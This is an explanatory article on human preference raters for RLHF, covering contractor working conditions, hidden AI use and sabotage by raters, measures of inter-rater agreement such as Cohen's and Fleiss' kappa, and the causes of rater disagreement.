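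They also allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, passed the data to clients and used interview recordings to train AI models. Mercor told the Journal that it strongly disputes the claims, which it called speculative, and that it complies with all relevant laws. Monitoring software might catch a rater who pastes prompts into a chatbot, but hackers could steal the records it creates. Leaked rating tasks can also reveal how developers train their models. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated.

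Mercor had already faced three class actions over its use of independent contractors, according to Futurism. AWU-CWA and TechEquity point out that independent contractors in the United States have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime pay.

### Do bad conditions produce bad labels?

Raters probably rush sometimes. A rater with three minutes for the ibuprofen pair might not have time to look anything up, so rushing would bias raters toward the wrong answer here as well as adding random mistakes.

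But most of the evidence above is about working conditions rather than the quality of the labels. Workers who say a deadline is too short know the task better than an outsider does, but they are also arguing for better conditions, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity didn't grade their work to see whether accuracy fell. The change at OpenAI between 2019 and 2020 is closer to a test, since hourly pay, paid training and more contact came with much better agreement. But because these changes came together, we can't tell how much each contributed or what effect raising pay alone would have.

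A vendor that already records time and test scores could cheaply test how time limits and pay affect accuracy. It could give randomly chosen raters a longer time limit on the same items and compare their accuracy with that of other raters, then do the same for hourly pay and pay per task. Until someone does this with preference raters, it's reasonable to believe that very short deadlines make labels less accurate on questions that need research, and to be less sure about the effect of pay.

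### Raters who use AI

When NVIDIA collected HelpSteer3-Preference, it let raters search the web but banned them from using language models, and both of its vendors took steps to enforce the ban. Mercor's contracts also prohibit their use. If a rater hands the task to a chatbot, the developer pays for a human judgement but gets an AI's, and the substitution goes unrecorded.

Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects in September 2026. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one called it the surest way to get fired quickly. Another admitted using AI, saying they "just needed a little boost", and shared what they presented as a termination letter about the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, told Cox that it removes experts immediately when it confirms they have used AI.

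Reviewers look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work. They must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and they may not use AI-detection tools, which are unreliable according to their instructions. They may not use AI either, even to correct their grammar or translate. They also mustn't tell a rater why they suspect AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide. This is sensible if the rater used AI, but an innocent rater with a formal style would have little to argue against. When contractors post examples in Slack and ask whether they are AI, "usually the answer is yes", one contractor told Cox. Nobody in Cox's account reports having tested how often such guesses are right.

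Word choice can reveal that a chatbot wrote a rater's critique or rewritten response, but a rater who only picks the better of two responses leaves no text to check. Dismissals for AI use therefore show that some raters use it, but not how many. They probably undercount it most in plain comparisons, where time records and computer monitoring are the main clues.

### Choosing the worst response on purpose

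A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. They doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. This is one anonymous account, and Cox doesn't link it to a particular developer or dataset.

A rater who always chose the worst response would be easy to catch, since they would fail nearly every test item. A rater who does it occasionally is much harder to tell apart from an honest one who finds the task difficult. If several raters judged each pair, they would usually outvote a lone saboteur. But Stiennon and colleagues normally collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more pairs. In a dataset like that, honest labels on other pairs can dilute the effect of a deliberately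 wrong label, but there are usually no other labels on the same pair to correct it.

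## How often do raters agree, and how is agreement measured?

To measure how often raters agree, a developer needs at least two people to judge the same pairs of responses. The simplest measure is the agreement rate. For projects with many raters, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines it as the probability that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. Most published rates for preferences between chatbot responses fall between 60 and 80 percent. Two people guessing between two responses would agree 50 percent of the time.

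### Correcting for chance

Raters can agree more than half of the time without reading anything, if they both tend to click on the same side of the screen. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa compares the agreement rate, A, with the rate expected by chance, C, which is calculated from how often each rater picks each response. Kappa is negative when raters agree less often than expected by chance.

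Suppose two raters judge the same 200 pairs and agree on 146 of them, or 73 percent. If each rater picks the first response 100 times, they would be expected to agree on 100 pairs by chance, 50 where both pick the first response and 50 where both pick the second. They agree on 46 more pairs than chance predicts, and perfect agreement would be 100 more, so kappa is 46/100, or 0.46.

Now suppose that each rater picks the first response 160 times, and they still agree on 146 pairs. Chance would give 128 matches on the first response (0.8 × 0.8 × 200) and 8 on the second, or 136 altogether. They agree on only 10 more pairs than that, out of a possible 64, so kappa is about 0.16. The problem is easier to see in the second responses, which each rater picks 40 times but both pick in the same pair only 13 times.

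Two raters would produce numbers like these if they mostly clicked on the first response, or if they were conscientious and the first response usually came from a better model. Randomising the order separates the two explanations, because a conscientious rater should then pick the first response about half the time. In that case C is 50 percent and kappa is 2A − 1, so kappa gives no information beyond the agreement rate.

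### Which coefficient suits which task

Cohen's kappa is meant for two raters who judge the same items and choose between unordered answers. For three or more raters per item, Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula, with A averaged over all pairs of raters and C calculated from everyone's pooled answers. Different people can judge different items, as long as each item gets the same number of judgements.

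*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) has an example with three raters, 100 comparisons and four possible labels, two of which are kinds of tie. All three raters gave the same label on 70 comparisons, and all three differed on 5. On the other 25, two raters agreed and the third differed, so only one of the three possible pairs matched. Average pairwise agreement was therefore about 78 percent. The reported Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 implies a chance level of about 25 percent, which is expected if raters used the four labels about equally. With two equally common labels, the same 78 percent would give a kappa of only 0.57.

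Scales with several steps need a measure that treats a small disagreement as less serious than a large one. NVIDIA uses quadratic-weighted kappa for its six-point preference scale:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared distance between raters) / (average squared distance expected by chance)

If each step counts as one, two raters who say "much better" about different responses are five steps apart, and the penalty is 25. Two who say "slightly better" about different responses are one step apart, and the penalty is 1. If they choose the same response but one says "slightly better" and the other "much better", they are two steps apart, and the penalty is 4. Weighted kappa can therefore penalize raters less for disagreeing about which response is better than for disagreeing about how much better it is. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss uses only which response won, so a developer who trains with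 it should also report how often raters chose the same response.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and the analyst chooses how to measure the distance between two labels. According to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), it can handle missing labels and raters who contribute unequal amounts of work, both of which are common in crowdsourced data. The choice of distance affects the result. For 400 comparisons of dementia-care dialogue, each judged by three raters, *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 but an alpha of 0.59, calculated by treating the three possible labels as ordered. If the middle label is a tie, this alpha counts two raters as disagreeing less when one picks a tie and the other a winner than when they pick opposite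 winners, which probably explains most of the gap.

Chance correction works badly when nearly every label is the same. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), two people and a language model checked a chatbot's responses for impoliteness and found none. Their agreement was 100 percent, but alpha was undefined because the labels did not vary. A report should therefore include the plain agreement rate and the share of each label alongside any coefficient.

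### Published figures

Two more sources show how much agreement depends on the question. For *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had three students compare pairs of responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. The raters in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and agreed at close to the chance rate. Inattention probably doesn't fully explain this, because they had passed two attention checks.

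The table lists these figures alongside those from the larger projects. If raters could declare a tie, the agreement expected by chance depends on how the researchers counted ties.

| Source | Task | Scale and ties | Chance level | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | Two-way choice; indifferent answers left out | 50% | 72% in training data, 73% in evaluations |
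| Ouyang and colleagues | Mostly customers' prompts | Ranking of 4 to 9 responses; ties encouraged | 50% if ties are left out | 72.6% for training raters, 77.3% for others |
| Bansal and colleagues | General instructions | Two responses or "equal"; half credit if only one verdict is "equal" | About 55% | 62.7%, one rater against the verdict of three |
| Zhou and colleagues | Users' prompts | Two-way choice; no ties | 50% | 70% for helpfulness, 86% for harmlessness |
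| *HREF* | 11 kinds of instruction | Two-way choice; ties allowed | 48.2% | 67.0%, one rater against the verdict of three |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | General prompts | Six-point scale; no ties | 0 | Weighted κ 0.489 before filtering, 0.878 after |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | General, science, code and multilingual prompts | Six-point scale; no ties | 0 | Weighted κ 0.890 after filtering |
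| *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) | Persuasiveness of arguments | Two-way choice | 50% for the rate, 0 for α | 56.0%; α 0.118 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) | Dementia-care dialogue | Three labels | 0 | Fleiss' κ 0.52; α 0.59 |
| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) | Comparisons described as "objectively decidable" | Four labels, two of them ties | 0 | Fleiss' κ 0.71 |

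The 55 percent for Bansal and colleagues is calculated for a rater who picks at random among the three answers. The 48.2 percent for *HREF* comes from the paper's own test of a program that picks one of the two responses at random and never declares a tie.

The last column is not a fair way to rank these projects, because random choice scores higher in some than in others. *HREF*'s 67.0 percent is about 19 points above random choice, while Bansal and colleagues' 62.7 percent is only seven or eight points above it. Bansal and colleagues' half-credit rule also favors raters who avoid a decision. The combined verdict of the other three raters was "equal" for about 31 percent of pairs, so someone who always answered "equal" would get full credit on those and half credit on the rest. That person would score about 65 percent, higher than the real raters did, but would have a kappa of 0.

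Raters also face easier judgments in some projects than in others. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI found that their own researchers agreed with each other about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two random outputs of the same trained model. They agreed about 80 percent of the time on the easiest, between a model's summary and a human-written one. Agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65 percent, for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs, to about 85 percent, for the best raters on the easiest. In *HREF*, agreement ranged from 59.5 percent for open-ended questions to 74.3 percent for reasoning about numerical data.

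To make the comparisons harder, Zhou and colleagues left out pairs of responses whose scores from an AI rater differed by 2.5 or more points on a five-point scale. But they also gave raters a list of features that a good response to each prompt should have, which probably made agreement easier. They don't define their agreement figures, and the definition matters when there are three raters. If all three agreed on 70 percent of the response pairs, the average agreement between two raters would be 80 percent, because one of the three possible pairs of raters still agrees whenever the vote is split.

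Stiennon and colleagues give their margins of error as one standard error, so a 95 percent interval around the 73 percent from their evaluations runs from about 69 to 77. Ouyang and colleagues use 95 percent intervals for their error bars. They describe their raters' agreement as "quite high" and compare it with the 73 percent that OpenAI's researchers reached on summaries. The two figures are close, but they come from different prompts, people and ways of handling ties, so they don't show that judging customers' prompts is as easy as judging summaries.

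Labels such as "moderate" hide these differences. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* uses the word for its Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, and Wang and colleagues use it for their weighted kappa of 0.489, although Fleiss' kappa treats all disagreements alike and weighted kappa penalises them by how far apart the ratings are. Comparisons within a project are safer. Zhou and colleagues used the same procedure to measure agreement on helpfulness (70 percent) and harmlessness (86 percent), so their raters very probably found harmlessness easier to agree on.

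### How dropping ties raises the figure

An invented example shows how much the treatment of ties can change measured agreement. Two raters judge 100 pairs of responses and may answer "equal". They choose the same winner on 60 pairs and opposite winners on 14. Both answer "equal" on 6 pairs, and on the other 20 one answers "equal" while the other picks a winner.

The agreement rate is 66 percent if only identical answers count. Giving half credit to the 20 pairs on which only one rater answered "equal" raises it to 76 percent. Dropping every pair on which either rater answered "equal" leaves 74 pairs and a rate of 81 percent. Kappa also depends on how ties are handled. If the raters favour neither response overall and answer "equal" at the same rate, kappa is 0.45 for all 100 pairs and 0.62 for the 74 without ties.

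Dropping ties is reasonable when measuring how often raters contradict each other if both have a preference. The resulting rate is a poor measure of how hard the whole set was, because dropping ties removes the pairs that raters found hardest to separate. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by publishing the full table of answers, so that anyone can calculate all three rates.

### How removing outliers raises it further

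Keeping only the three most similar judgements of each pair, as NVIDIA does, also raises the reported figure. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues then dropped the 10 percent of pairs on which the highest and lowest of the three remaining scores differed by more than 2. The scores run from −3 to 3 and skip zero, with negative numbers favouring the first response and positive numbers the second. If four raters give −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3. The highest and lowest differ by 4, so the pair is dropped. Together, the two filters raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Also leaving out pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

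The first jump is so large partly because the penalty is squared, so a few raters with strong, opposing opinions account for much of the total disagreement, and the filter targets those cases.

Selecting labels because they agree guarantees higher agreement, even if the labels are meaningless. If five raters each tossed a coin to choose between two responses, at least three would choose the same one. Keeping only the three closest labels for each pair would therefore produce 100 percent agreement, even though no rater had read the responses.

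NVIDIA's raters agreed well above chance even before filtering, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. Wang and colleagues take the increase to 0.843 after filtering as a sign that removing outliers is an effective way to improve agreement, but removing outliers raises agreement in any data, good or bad. The filter may also have removed many real mistakes. To test whether it makes labels more accurate, they could set aside one rater's judgement before filtering each pair, then check how well the filtered label predicts it. Comparing the filtered label with an expert's judgement would be an even better test.

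The later dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, has a weighted kappa of 0.890, ranging from 0.857 for multilingual prompts to 0.897 for code. Wang and colleagues attribute this agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers, but a single figure measured after all three doesn't show how much each contributed. They compare it with 0.878 for the earlier dataset, but that figure excludes pairs whose average rating rounded to zero, while the new one includes them. With those pairs included, the earlier dataset's kappa is 0.843, so the improvement is probably larger than their table suggests.

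The lower multilingual figure doesn't necessarily mean that those raters disagreed more. Their labels were closer to the middle of the scale, so less disagreement was expected by chance, and the same gap between two raters lowered the figure more.

### From agreement to accuracy

Developers would often rather know how many labels are right than how many match. With some strong assumptions, they can work it out from the agreement rate. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer, that each rater finds it with the same probability p, and that raters make their mistakes independently. With only two possible answers, two raters agree when they are both right or both wrong:

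A = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives:

p = [1 + √(2A − 1)] / 2

For the 72 percent agreement in Stiennon and colleagues' training data, 2A − 1 is 0.44, its square root is about 0.66, and p is about 0.83. On these assumptions, each rater is right about 83 percent of the time, so about a sixth of the labels are wrong. The disagreement rate is higher, at 28 percent, because two raters disagree whenever only one of them is wrong. By the same formula, 65 percent agreement corresponds to 77 percent accuracy, and 85 percent agreement to 92 percent accuracy.

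Under the same assumptions, a low kappa can be misleading. Two raters who are each right 83 percent of the time agree on 72 percent of pairs, however often the first response is better. If the first response is better in half of the pairs, their kappa is 0.44. If it is better in 80 percent of them, their kappa falls to about 0.33, although the raters are just as accurate.

### What a majority vote adds

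If one rater is right 83 percent of the time, three raters who vote will be right more often. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The majority is right about 92 percent of the time. Suppose a researcher who, like each rater, is right 83 percent of the time judges the same pair. The majority and the researcher agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens about 78 percent of the time. A single rater would agree with the researcher 72 percent of the time.

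Stiennon and colleagues observed almost exactly this. On pairs with enough shared judgements, taking the most common label from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. On these assumptions, even a panel that never made a mistake would match the researcher only 83 percent of the time, because the researcher would be wrong the rest of the time.

The calculation gives another reason not to rank the published figures. The same raters would agree 72 percent of the time when compared with each other and 78 percent when compared with a majority of three. Bansal and colleagues and *HREF* both compare one rater with the verdict of three others, so comparing raters in pairs would probably have given them lower figures.

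A developer can get a majority vote of three people without paying for three judgements on every pair. The third vote can change the result only if the first two differ, so the developer can ask two people and add a third when they disagree. This gives the same verdict as asking all three and, at 72 percent agreement, takes an average of 2.28 judgements per pair. For training data, the extra money might still be better spent on single labels for more pairs. Extra votes are more useful in an evaluation set, which is smaller and which developers reuse to compare many models.

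### Why the fit doesn't prove that disagreement is error

The formulas would be the same if nobody had made a mistake, so the close match between the predicted 78 percent and the observed 77 doesn't show that the assumptions are right. Suppose that on every pair, 83 percent of people honestly prefer one response and 17 percent prefer the other. Two people drawn at random would agree 72 percent of the time, and a majority of three would match another person 78 percent of the time. In that case, p would be the share of people with the more common preference, and a "wrong" label would be a minority opinion.

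A slightly more realistic version fits the data at least as well. Suppose that people split 90 to 10 on half of the pairs and 74 to 26 on the other half, again with no errors. Two people would agree 72 percent of the time, and a person would agree with a majority of three 77 percent of the time. OpenAI's measurements are too uncertain for the one-point difference between this result and the previous one to favour either explanation.

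The increase implies that on many of the pairs where raters disagreed, one response must have had more support than the other, whether because it was right or because more people liked it. Suppose instead that everyone agreed on 44 percent of the pairs and was equally likely to choose either response on the rest. Two raters would still agree 72 percent of the time, but adding votes would not raise agreement, because the majority choice on an evenly split pair is no more predictable than a single vote.

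OpenAI's researchers provide some evidence that error caused part of the disagreement. Their agreement rose to about 95 percent on comparisons they had discussed with one another. Discussion can reveal an invented detail that one person overlooked, which often changes that person's mind. But it can also lead someone to adopt a colleague's taste or give way, so the 95 percent figure doesn't show how much of the original disagreement was due to error.

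The assumption of independent errors may also fail. If raters make the same mistakes, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. For example, if every rater made the same mistake on one pair in ten, an overall agreement rate of 72 percent would mean that each was right about 73 percent of the time, instead of 83. The formula can't reveal this because it uses only the agreement rate, not the correct labels. For the same reason, it has a second solution for 72 percent agreement, in which each rater is right only 17 percent of the time.

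Raters can agree at a normal rate on a single pair even when most of them are wrong. Suppose response A falsely claims that ibuprofen is safe with any blood-pressure medicine. Four out of five raters in a large pool believe the claim and choose A, while the rest know better and choose B. Two raters drawn at random would agree 68 percent of the time, which would be in line with the published figures. A majority vote of three raters would choose A about 90 percent of the time.

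## Why do raters disagree?

Two raters may choose different responses because one made a mistake, because they want different things, or because at least one had no settled preference and formed one during the task. A rater who believes the false claim about ibuprofen in response A has made a mistake. If both responses were accurate, one rater could still want four paragraphs and another three sentences, and neither would be wrong. A rater with no view on how a chatbot should answer such questions might pick A on Monday and B on Thursday.

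A developer should correct a mistake, record a difference in taste, and give little weight to a choice that the same rater wouldn't repeat. All three lower the agreement rate, so the developer can't use it to tell them apart.

### Mistakes and missed details

Some disagreements come from mistakes that raters find when they re-check labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), raters judged whether texts were factually consistent. In one round of checking, 69.3 percent of the labels that changed went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one rater had found a problem that the other had overlooked. If the raters had differed only in taste, we would expect a more even split between the two directions.

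Some mistakes look like reasonable differences of interpretation until someone checks them. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four raters decided whether one statement followed from another and explained their labels. They then reviewed their own and one another's explanations, and found errors as well as legitimate alternative readings. The study did not deal with preferences.

Raters can make mistakes when they don't pay attention. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) looked for inattention in preference rating by blurring the text, so that raters had to move the mouse over words to read them, and recording the movements. Their 300 raters judged 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, with three raters per pair.

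Raters often decided before reaching the end of a response, but skimming didn't explain their disagreements. Raters who agreed had read about 58 percent of the words and raters who disagreed about 57 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Raters skipped more words as a response went on, especially in the response they rejected, so a warning in the last sentence is easier to miss than one in the first.

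In 54 percent of trials, raters returned to a part they had already read, most often in the response they chose. Raters who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed switched more often between the two responses and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. The raters who disagreed seem to have been undecided, perhaps because the responses were close in quality. If carelessness were the main cause of disagreement, they should have read faster.

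These differences are small, and raters don't normally read blurred text through a moving window. Mouse movements also can't reveal the mistake if a rater reads every word of A's claim about ibuprofen and believes it.

### Raters who want different things

*Diverging Preferences* sorts disagreements by cause, using two datasets with every rater's label. In MultiPref, four raters compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and could call a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. For the 12,000 pairs in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, the paper treats each rater as preferring the response they scored higher for helpfulness.

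"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" counts a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs where every rating was a tie or a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. In 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

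The researchers drew up their categories by reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each to see whether they could apply the categories consistently, and their agreement was moderate. The table groups the ten categories into four classes. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one pair can have several causes.

| Class | Categories, with share of diverging pairs in MultiPref / HelpSteer2 | Example |
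|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt (20% / 22%) | Asked to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one response describes itself as a server and the other displays a command prompt |
| Response style | Length (38% / 44%), format (20% / 32%), aesthetic taste (14% / 22%), complexity (10% / 10%) | Asked whether gold or silver makes a better necklace for a gift, one response takes 356 words and the other 53 |
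| Refusals | Safety, capabilities, complying versus refusing, one refusal versus another (4–20% / 0–4% each) | Asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, one response refuses and the other helps |
| Errors | Invented facts, broken output and other errors (14% / 24%) | Asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a mathematical group, one response offers a method for finding prime numbers |

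More than 75 percent of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. That is surely right for many of these pairs. For example, both readings of the PostgreSQL prompt are sensible. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) recommends the word "variation" for such cases because "disagreement" implies that the two views can't both be right.

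The evidence for "most" is weaker. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts, without asking the raters. Their "errors" category covers errors in the responses, and no category covers a rater misreading something or clicking the wrong button. If a rater missed a false claim in the longer of two responses, the pair could easily end up under "length". The researchers also categorized only the pairs on which raters disagreed. To show that length causes disagreement, they would need to find that length differs more in those pairs than in pairs on which raters agreed.

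A diverging share of 39 percent also doesn't rule out plain error. If every pair had a right answer and each of four raters found it 83 percent of the time, the previous section's figure for OpenAI's raters, at least two of them would disagree on 52 percent of pairs. *Diverging Preferences* therefore makes a good case that differences in taste are common, but doesn't establish what share of all disagreement they cause.

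### Countries and groups

If raters want different things, some of the differences may follow nationality or culture. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. One group of users might prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and another might prefer a secular one.

Before collecting the Community Alignment dataset, researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose from four responses to each, three of which the researchers had prepared to express different values. They then scored people from 0 to 1 on two scales used in international research on values. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression.

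In all five countries, people's scores clustered around the middle but varied widely, so nationality alone would be a poor guide to what a rater wants. The researchers also scored 21 language models on the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell at the secular and self-expressive ends, and their range covered only 41 percent of people's scores.

Some of the variation between people may come from chance rather than values. About 70 percent of the prompts concerned these two scales, so if they were evenly divided, each person answered about seven prompts per scale. The scores of people who chose at random among the three prepared responses would also cluster around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. One could check for lasting preferences by testing whether people's scores on half of the prompts predict their scores on the other half.

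*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers far more countries, with 1,500 people from 75 of them, and links each rating to a detailed profile of the rater. But participants wrote their own prompts, and each prompt has only one rater. Differences between countries could therefore come from what people asked as well as what they preferred, so the ratings can't give a clean estimate of how far two nationalities would disagree about the same pair of responses. The participants were also all English speakers, and *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another multi-country dataset, describes PRISM as heavily Western.

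How well raters' demographics explain their disagreement depends on the task. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews research on rater disagreement across many language tasks. It cites studies in which gender, race and political attitudes were associated with different judgements of hate speech and toxicity. On less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings, demographic traits didn't consistently explain the differences. Even for offensive language, one study found that raters' moral values mattered more than their geographic or cultural background. A developer that recruits a balanced mix of nationalities may therefore still miss much of the variation behind rater disagreement.

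### Preferences produced for the task

Labels can also differ when raters had no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that RLHF relies on three assumptions: each person has a preference about a response, the task captures it, and combining many labels recovers the truth when people disagree. They question whether the labels reflect preferences at all, whereas most critics have focused on how labels are combined.

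They draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decision-making. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Psychologists later found that people may choose one option over another and yet give the other a higher rating. From this research, Ghafouri and colleagues derive four kinds of label:

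- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but wants to complete the task. It carries no information about values.
- A constructed preference is one that the person assembles on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information, but a different wording or setting could change it.
- A measurement artefact comes from a failure in the rating process, such as confusion about the task.
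- A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and under different wordings.

They accept that many ratings, especially choices between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one, probably reflect genuine preferences. They worry more about ratings that involve harm, political neutrality, emotional support and other questions of value.

Researchers searched the PRISM dataset for people who had rated very similar prompts and responses more than once. Scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 cases, or 20 percent. In 44 of the 136, the prompt and response were identical. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at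 87 one time and 54 another.

The 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers chose them for being inconsistent. Some of the changes may also be reasonable. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that PRISM's participants rated up to four responses together on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the number. So the same greeting could deserve a lower rating next to better ones.

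Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers call this a constructed preference, but the person could equally have failed to realise that the more technical wording described the same danger.

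The more consistent half of these raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency isn't random noise. The scale may explain part of the gap, because a rater who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

The Bradley–Terry model can treat changeable choices as weak preferences. If someone picks A three times out of four, a reward model can learn a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences that weigh real considerations. They don't accept it where a choice follows the wording or the order of the responses, because a reward model shouldn't learn those effects, or where the rater had no preference at all.

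Raters' explanations do little to show why they disagree. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare responses from HH-RLHF and explain their choices. On one trial in five, the explanation page presented the response the person had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9 percent of the 200 swaps. One praised a swapped response as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they evidently remembered something about it.

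Wu concludes that the task used to collect preferences also shapes them. But the explanation page didn't show the other response, so people may have forgotten the details or trusted the page. The experiment is better evidence against taking written reasons at face value than against the choices themselves, which researchers can test only by asking people to choose again.

### Asking the same person twice

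Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared responses to their own ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0 percent). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first marked "much better" (73.9 percent) and 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (58.6 percent).

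These people knew what their own queries meant, so misreading someone else's intention can't explain the changes. Some changes may have been mild, since participants could also answer "about the same", and that answer would not have counted as preferring the same response.

The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95 percent interval for the overall rate would run from about 57 to 77 percent, and the real uncertainty is wider because there were only ten people. A gap as large as the one between strong and slight preferences would arise by chance about one time in six. Measuring the overall rate to within three points would take about 930 independent comparisons.

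If larger tests confirmed the 68 percent figure, unstable choices could account for much of the disagreement in some datasets, without any difference in taste. By the formula in the previous section, and ignoring ties, each judgement would match the person's usual choice about 80 percent of the time. Two people with identical tastes would then also agree only 68 percent of the time, which is within the range of published agreement rates.

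The larger tests that come closest to having raters repeat a judgment later changed more than the date. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 raters from a graduate course judged 720 pairs from HH-RLHF in two formats, scoring each response separately at one time and comparing the pair at another. Raters gave the same verdict both times on 60 percent of pairs, counting "no preference" as a verdict, hardly more than the 59 percent agreement between two different people who compared the same pair. The gap in Cohen's kappa was larger, 0.50 for the same rater and 0.40 for different raters, so raters did have some consistent tastes of their own. The change of format may also have lowered their agreement with themselves.

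The same two people judged each pair in both formats, so a lasting difference in taste should have appeared in both. But when they strongly disagreed about a pair in one format, they rarely did in the other. This is evidence against lasting differences, but it isn't decisive, because a harsh rater and a lenient one can give different scores and still prefer the same response.

Studies of other tasks give mixed results. Xu and Jurgens report a 2025 study in which raters were inconsistent about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. But in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were, and their answers were stable after a substantial delay, even with the order reversed. People may find it easier to be consistent when describing responses than when stating a preference.

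### Telling the explanations apart

A researcher can tell the explanations apart by changing one factor at a time and comparing the labels. The table lists the expected result of each test.

| Test | A rater made a mistake | Raters want different things | A rater had no settled preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the pair later, in reverse order | A slip disappears, but a false belief gives the same choice | Each rater repeats their choice | Choices change in no consistent direction |
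| Adjudicate, by showing raters the evidence and each other's reasons | The mistaken rater withdraws the label | Both raters keep their labels | The rater may follow whichever argument stands out |
| Make the prompt clearer | Little changes, unless the rater had misread it | Agreement rises if raters had assumed different requests, but not if their tastes differ | Choices may become steadier |
| Ask more raters | Most choose the better response, unless they share the mistake | A lasting split appears, perhaps along group lines | A split appears, but individuals change sides |

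Raters may disagree because they have different fixed preferences or because each person's choices vary. Asking the same raters to judge a pair again can distinguish these causes, but adding more raters can't. Suppose 70 percent of raters choose response A over response B. Perhaps 70 percent of people always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or perhaps everyone picks A 70 percent of the time. In both cases, two different people agree 58 percent of the time. When the same people judge the pair again, they repeat their choice every time if their preferences are fixed, but only 58 percent of the time if their choices vary. A developer with money for extra judgements should therefore spend some of it on repeats.

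A rater can choose consistently and still misunderstand the criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass a repeat test, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values. Interviewing them about how they understood the criterion would reveal that they had interpreted it differently.

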